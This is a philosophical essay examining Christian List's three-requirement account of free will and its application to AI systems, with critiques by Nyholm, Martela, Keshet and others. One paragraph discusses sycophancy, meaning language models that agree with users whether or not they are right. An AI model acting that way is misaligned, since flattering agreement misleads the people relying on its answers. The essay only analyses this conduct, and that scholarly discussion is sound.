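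List replies that this changes the question. Indeterminism at the level of the agent means that the agent-level state doesn't fix what comes next. Insisting that the microstate does fix it only repeats his own assumption that physics is deterministic. He compares people to the weather in *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), an interview with the magazine Nautilus. Today's weather leaves several forecasts open even if every air molecule moves deterministically, and meteorologists ignore the molecules because they are looking for patterns, not because they are ignorant. He could add that an observer who could track every particle would still see that "deciding" can lead to tea or to coffee, so having more than one possible outcome doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

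So "ignorance" is the wrong word for the openness List describes. But his reply doesn't settle what we should hold fixed when we ask what someone could have done. Gebharter holds the microstate fixed, while List holds fixed only what a theory of human agency would mention. List draws support from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of something". We can't fly in view of our physiology, but we can fly to Paris in view of the available transport. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean that he could have in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the history of every particle.

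List is surely right about how people ordinarily talk, and judges don't ask about particles either. But the sceptic is deliberately asking a different question, which is whether anyone deserves blame for an act that the state of the world before their birth had already made certain. Judges ignore this question, but that doesn't answer it. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* argues that List's view doesn't address the traditional problem, and Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, conclude that it does not break the deadlock between the two sides.

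List also suggests that there may be no fundamental level for the sceptic to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of ever finer levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. This doesn't help his case much, because if any level beneath the agent is deterministic, its state already determines whether the person takes tea, whatever the levels below it are like.

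His better argument is that scientists treat the alternatives as real. Economists and psychologists model people as choosing from a set of options, and List applies the indispensability argument to these options too. The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether these options might be only what the agent believes to be possible. List answers that decision theorists already distinguish the options a person has from the ones they consider, so the theorists can't mean only the options a person believes possible.

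This answers Rosen, but "could have" can still be read another way. An economist who says that a shopper could have bought the more expensive loaf may mean only that the shopper had the money and would have got it if they had tried to buy it. List rejected this compatibilist reading, but economics seems to work just as well with it. He has a case that ordinary people mean more than this by "could have". It is much less clear that scientists do, and his argument that alternatives are real depends on the sciences.

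### What makes the arm go up

The third challenge is that even if people have intentions and options, their intentions don't cause their actions. Kim argued that if someone's brain state is enough to cause a movement, a separate mental cause adds nothing. List and the philosopher Peter Menzies sum up the popular version of this argument in the title of *My brain made me do it* (2017).

Their answer depends on what a cause is. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), they define a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. C is a difference-making cause of E if two counterfactuals are true:

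- If C were present, E would be present.
- If C were absent, E would be absent.

We check them by looking at the possible situations where C is present that are most similar to the actual one, and then at the most similar ones where C is absent.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote for a motion. Her intention to vote for it passes both tests, because her arm goes up if she has the intention and stays down if she doesn't. The exact state of her brain, meaning the complete pattern of firing neurons, passes only the first test. Whenever that pattern occurs, her arm goes up. But if the pattern had been absent, the most similar situation is one in which, say, a single neuron fired a moment later. She would still have intended to vote for the motion and raised her arm. The exact brain state is therefore too specific to be the cause. Similarly, a pigeon trained to peck at anything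 red pecks at a crimson card because the card is red, not because it is crimson.

List and Menzies also discuss an experiment by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The predictions were based on average firing rates, and many different patterns of individual firings can produce the same average. So the exact pattern again seems too specific.

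But an average firing rate is also a brain state, and it might pass both tests. List and Menzies can accept this, because they allow that some mental states may turn out to be identical to brain states. The intention and the brain state would then be the same cause. List expects such matches to be rare, because there are vastly more possible sets of physical states than finite descriptions to pick them out. This shows that most sets have no such description, but intentions don't correspond to a random sample of sets, so it doesn't show that most intentions lack one.

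The result also depends on which situations count as most similar. If the slightest change in the firing pattern would have kept the arm down, the exact pattern would pass the second test and would be a cause alongside the intention. List and Menzies prove this and conclude that whether a brain state excludes a mental cause is an empirical question about each system. For voting, their assumption that a slightly different pattern would still have raised the arm seems safe, since people raise their arms without repeating the same pattern each time.

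Kim would say that he meant causation in a stronger sense, in which a cause *produces* its effect. List and Menzies find this notion unclear. If it means only that the cause is enough for the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to get pregnant. Kim's defenders could try to explain production further, but List's third requirement is about control, and control is about making a difference.

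Libet's experiments of the early 1980s raise a similar worry. He asked people to move at a moment of their choice and found that brain activity built up before they felt any intention to move. List points out that participants could still abort the movement after the activity had begun, so the activity was not enough to cause the movement and fails the first test. Spontaneous movements in a laboratory are also poor evidence about decisions that people plan for months.

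### Choice or luck

Alfred Mele raised a problem for List's requirement that a free agent have alternatives. If everything in a person's mind is compatible with choosing either tea or coffee, which one they choose seems to be a matter of luck.

List answers that an open choice need not be a random one. Luther could have recanted, but reaffirming his views was the only option he could fully endorse, and he did it because he intended to. List thinks this ability to do otherwise is compatible with the third requirement, because control over an act can be reliable without being infallible. He requires only that the act follows the intention in the most similar possible situations. In more remote ones, the agent might have the same intention and do something else.

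This works well for Luther, although it gives him only the freedom to act against his convictions. List accepts this, and says that people do not generally have the possibility of doing otherwise *with endorsement*. The breakfast case is harder for him. If the person likes tea and coffee equally, they take tea intentionally, but only the difference between x1 and x2 explains why they took tea rather than coffee. List insists that having options is different from being subject to chance, because our theories of behaviour treat people as choosers, not randomising devices. That describes the distinction but doesn't explain what settles an evenly balanced choice. This omission hardly matters when the choice is between drinks, but a witness torn between telling the truth and protecting a friend may be blamed for a choice that nothing in their character or reasons explains.

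## Whether an AI system can have free will

List defines his three requirements for free will without reference to brains, so he can apply them to machines unchanged. He does so in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which he first posted in late 2024 and finished in August 2025 for the journal Synthese. He mainly wants to explain what an AI system would need to have free will, and he leaves open whether any existing system has it. The free will would belong to the AI system as a whole rather than the computer that runs it, just as human free will belongs to the person rather than the brain. A phone, for example, doesn't acquire free will by running an app.

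### Do language models believe anything?

An intentional agent needs beliefs, and many people doubt that language models have any. A model may contradict itself when two users ask it the same thing, or when one user rewords a question, so its answers don't seem to reflect a stable internal state. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they produce words that fit the input statistically. If the models do nothing more than that, they fail List's first requirement.

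List relies on a reply by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and that task does not involve judging truth. But an accurate picture of the world could be very useful for predicting text, just as it is useful to a person working out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Beliefs might therefore develop as a by-product of training. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have them is "largely an empirical matter", and List agrees. Their paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, gives his side only limited support, though, because they found no reliable way to infer a model's beliefs from its internal states.

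List also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who examined the internal activity of language models as they processed news headlines and the names of places and historical figures. This activity encoded locations and dates across different wordings of the prompt, and some individual artificial neurons tracked space or time. The study is good evidence against the view that language models only parrot text, but a stored location is a belief in List's sense only if it also guides what the system does.

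*Interrogating artificial agency* sensibly argues that we have to look at both architecture and behaviour, and notes that critics dismiss ChatGPT as a next-token predictor despite the huge range of things it can do. The case for attributing beliefs seems stronger for AI agents than for chatbots. If a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and changes its plan, it is hard to explain why without saying what the agent believed the code did and what it was trying to achieve. List says much less about whether language models have stable goals, which his definition also requires.

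### Options and control

List thinks the second requirement, alternative possibilities, follows almost automatically once we explain a system as an agent, because such an explanation describes the system as choosing among several options in light of its goals. Many AI researchers describe their systems in the same terms that economists use for people. After an accident, an investigator may also ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction *rather than* stopping, and the answer has to treat stopping as one of the car's options.

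But as with the economist's shopper, "could have stopped" may mean only that the car would have stopped if its software had scored stopping higher. The same is true of any program that compares options, however simple. So these explanations show that the car represents alternatives, but to show that it actually has them, List needs his own notion of what is possible at the level of the agent.

The third requirement, causal control, is met if the system's representations and goals explain its actions better than the low-level details of its code do. Suppose a self-driving car brakes because it has classified a shape ahead as a pedestrian. It would have driven on if it had classified the shape as a shadow, but it would still have braked if a few numbers in its computations had been slightly different. The classification is then the difference-making cause. If meaningless changes in the computation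 regularly made the car drive on despite the same classification and goals, the low-level explanation would be better and the car would lack causal control.

Whether actions depend on internal states should be easier to check in machines than in people, because engineers can change a program's internal states and run it again. List doesn't report any such checks. He argues that people want AI systems whose decisions they can understand, which gives developers a reason to build systems whose actions depend on stable beliefs and goals. This argument is not evidence that anyone has built such a system.

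### The chess computer and the thermostat

List himself raises the worry that his test would be useless if every program passed it. We can describe a chess computer as considering the legal moves in each position and choosing the one that its objective function, a formula for scoring moves, ranks highest. But we can also describe it as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next, without mentioning goals or options. Likewise, the thermostat's mechanism already explains its behaviour. List concludes that ascribing free will to either would be over-interpretation.

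List has changed his mind about how good the agent-based explanation must be. In the abstract of the 2024 draft, he asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent. In the 2025 abstracts, he asks only for "good explanatory reasons" to do so. In the March 2025 draft, he also replaces "indispensable" with "superior" in the passage about the chess computer. In the final version, he still treats an indispensable explanation as especially strong evidence, but no longer requires one.

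The weaker test lets in systems whose code experts could follow, but whose behaviour makes more sense in terms of goals. The chess computer is a candidate. Its fixed rule covers far too many positions to write out one by one. We can state the rule briefly only by mentioning the objective function, and List concedes in a footnote that one might then say we are still using the language of choice. A person playing against a strong program will also predict its moves much better by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing its code. If "superior" is the standard, the chess computer arguably passes and only the thermostat clearly fails.

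The stricter test would rule out every AI system, because someone with unlimited time and a complete record of the code could explain any digital system without treating it as an agent. List avoids this by suggesting that a system may qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are *practically* infeasible. That seems the right reading, but it too might let the chess computer qualify.

List could answer this with his own remark that judgements of free will may come in degrees, since agency, options and control can each be richer or narrower. A program that can only choose chess moves would then have a very thin kind of free will. This is less strange than it sounds, but List would have to give up his firm "no". The weaker test also makes his case for free will in AI weaker, in this respect, than his case for free will in people. He defends human free will with an indispensability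 argument, and an explanation that is merely better than its rivals gives us less reason to believe in what it describes.

Language models are hard to place on this scale. The forum post *Tools, agents, and sycophantic things* discusses models that agree with their users whether or not the users are right. We can explain this by saying that the model recognises what the user thinks and infers what they would like to hear, or by saying that its training rewarded agreeable answers. The first explanation may be more useful to a user, and the second may be more useful to a developer who wants to fix the problem. List's test doesn't specify whose purposes decide which explanation is better.

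### Deterministic code and human prompts

An obvious objection to free will in AI is that computers run deterministic algorithms. List notes that almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey call themselves compatibilists, but he can't rely on those who deny that free will requires alternative possibilities, because he thinks it does. He answers the objection as he does for humans, by distinguishing levels of description. The state of all the system's logic gates may determine what it does next, even though its beliefs and goals leave more than one action open.

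Some earlier writers on machine free will connected free will with unpredictability, which List thinks is a mistake. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else, but the choice is still his.

The objection that an agent's options seem open only because we don't know its full physical state is stronger for machines. An engineer can often save a program's complete state, including its random seed, and rerun it to get the same action, which no one can do with a person. List could answer, in line with what he says about people, that the engineer is holding fixed more than the agent's beliefs and goals. The engineer could also keep the beliefs and goals the same, change only the seed and see whether the system acts differently, a test nobody can run on humans. If it does, more than one action is open to it in List's sense. But then a random number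 settles the choice, which makes the problem of luck especially clear.

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on the ethics of robots, objects that AI systems don't act on their own. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't go anywhere until somebody gives it a destination. Nyholm therefore sees its agency as part of a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List replies that he claims free will only for the periods when a system is making choices. Between prompts, he suggests, the system may be like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

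List's reply is convincing about initiative. Employees also work on tasks that other people give them, and they still make choices along the way. The reply has also become less hypothetical, because AI agents can now work on software for hours after a single instruction. But if a person supervises the AI and approves every step, Nyholm's description still seems better than List's.

### Free will in companies

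List had made a parallel argument about companies, courts and states in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023). The philosopher Kendy Hess had defended corporate free will in 2014 on the grounds that companies act for their own reasons, but she said little about whether they could do otherwise. List argues that they could. When a firm begins discussing whether to enter a new market, both choices may still be possible, and a court must by law approach a case with an open mind.

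List thinks companies can also control what they do. The company's intention makes the difference to its action, whereas individual members' views could often change without affecting the result. In a large vote, usually no single member is decisive. And in a case like the electrocution guard, where no member shares the company's view, it would be hard to find an individual whose intention caused the action.

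The argument about options is easier to make for groups than for machines. A company consists of people who face choices themselves, and List points out that the company may have options simply because they do. An AI system consists of logic gates, so the argument has to rest entirely on the model of levels.

### Martela on Voyager and an imaginary drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further than List and holds that some AI agents already have free will. His 2025 paper in the journal AI and Ethics applies the three requirements to two systems, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. The first, Voyager, uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft. It proposes its own tasks, writes code to carry them out and keeps the code that works. The second, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin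 drone. The Debrief quotes Martela's claim that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain both is to assume that they have goals, alternatives and intentions that guide their behaviour.

Martela's analysis is conceptual, not experimental, so the drone example shows only what would follow if somebody built a machine that worked as described. Voyager is a better example because its current task is written in words. If we replaced "mine iron" with "build a shelter", Voyager would presumably write different code and do something else, and causal control requires this kind of dependence. But calling an explanation based on Voyager's goals the "only viable" one goes too far, since we can also explain its behavior through its prompts, its stored programs and the feedback it gets from the game.

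Martela says these systems have "functional free will". List welcomes the analysis but dislikes the label. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, which is a property of agents, while the label suggests that there is also a superior, physical kind.

In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela says we can blame an AI drone for what it does, much as we blame a dog that attacks a child and try to train it. The developer, like the dog's owner, would still be mainly responsible. List would probably call this correction rather than moral blame, since he thinks an animal can have free will without being a moral agent.

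### Can a machine change its ultimate goals?

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran accept List's three requirements for free will as necessary but say that they amount only to "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue goals without a human in constant control. They think strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. A self-driving car can change its route, but it can't decide that driving people around is pointless. They argue that nobody can revise their goals in this way unless things matter to them, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and regret.

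List finished his paper before this criticism came out, but his texts suggest some answers. His point that no human controls everything that formed their character doesn't answer the Sharif argument, since people do sometimes give up what they used to live for. A better answer is that revising goals may not require consciousness. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects once there was a vaccine. If List is right that groups have no experiences, this group changed its main purpose without having any. The Sharif philosophers could reply that its conscious members did the caring, and an AI system has no such members. The example therefore leaves open whether a machine could do the same.

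They also cite studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. List leaves consciousness out of his definitions of both free will and agency, and adds that a being with experiences might control nothing. This is reasonable as a method, but List also appeals to common sense when he uses the ordinary idea of a fork in the road to defend alternative possibilities, so he can't simply ignore ordinary ideas about consciousness.

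They also object, mistakenly, that List treats descriptions of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing. His third requirement is that such states cause actions.

They worry that, in practice, developers will escape blame by saying "the system decided, not us". List's distinction between free will and moral responsibility partly answers this, because a system may decide something without being fit to take the blame. Humans also keep their share of responsibility, and his licensing rule is meant to stop such evasion in high-stakes settings. But he can't prevent a company from using the words "free will" to impress a jury or the public.

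### Whether the words mean anything to the machine

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, doesn't cite List but rejects the functionalism behind his account. He argues that responsible agents must be able to make commitments and regard their actions as their own. This requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that their thoughts are about something for the agents themselves. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely broken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls this derived intentionality and thinks it is the only kind language models have.

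He adds that choosing a token at random from a list of probable ones is not a choice in the sense that matters. List can agree, because he doesn't think randomness gives anyone control either. In his account, whether a model has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it, not on whether it picks its tokens at random.

Their real disagreement is about meaning. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for capturing statistical patterns in language, and infers that the model doesn't grasp what the words mean. But as Levinstein and Herrmann argue, the aim of training doesn't settle what develops inside the model. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models generate text by sampling only after training ends, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers during training and is rewarded for the better ones.

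Keshet replies to functionalists that the right organisation doesn't make a system's states meaningful *for the system*. If he means that the system must be conscious, he is making experience a requirement for agency, which List refuses to do. List admits in *Do group agents have free will?*, though, that people with a more demanding notion of agency are unlikely to accept his analysis. If Keshet doesn't mean consciousness, he needs to say what is missing. A coding agent that expects to find a file, discovers that it isn't there and changes its plan corrects an error in a way that no thermometer can.

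Keshet may still be right about responsibility. He notes that a language model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. List could count such a model as an agent with free will, but it would not yet meet List's condition that a moral agent act on its moral judgements.
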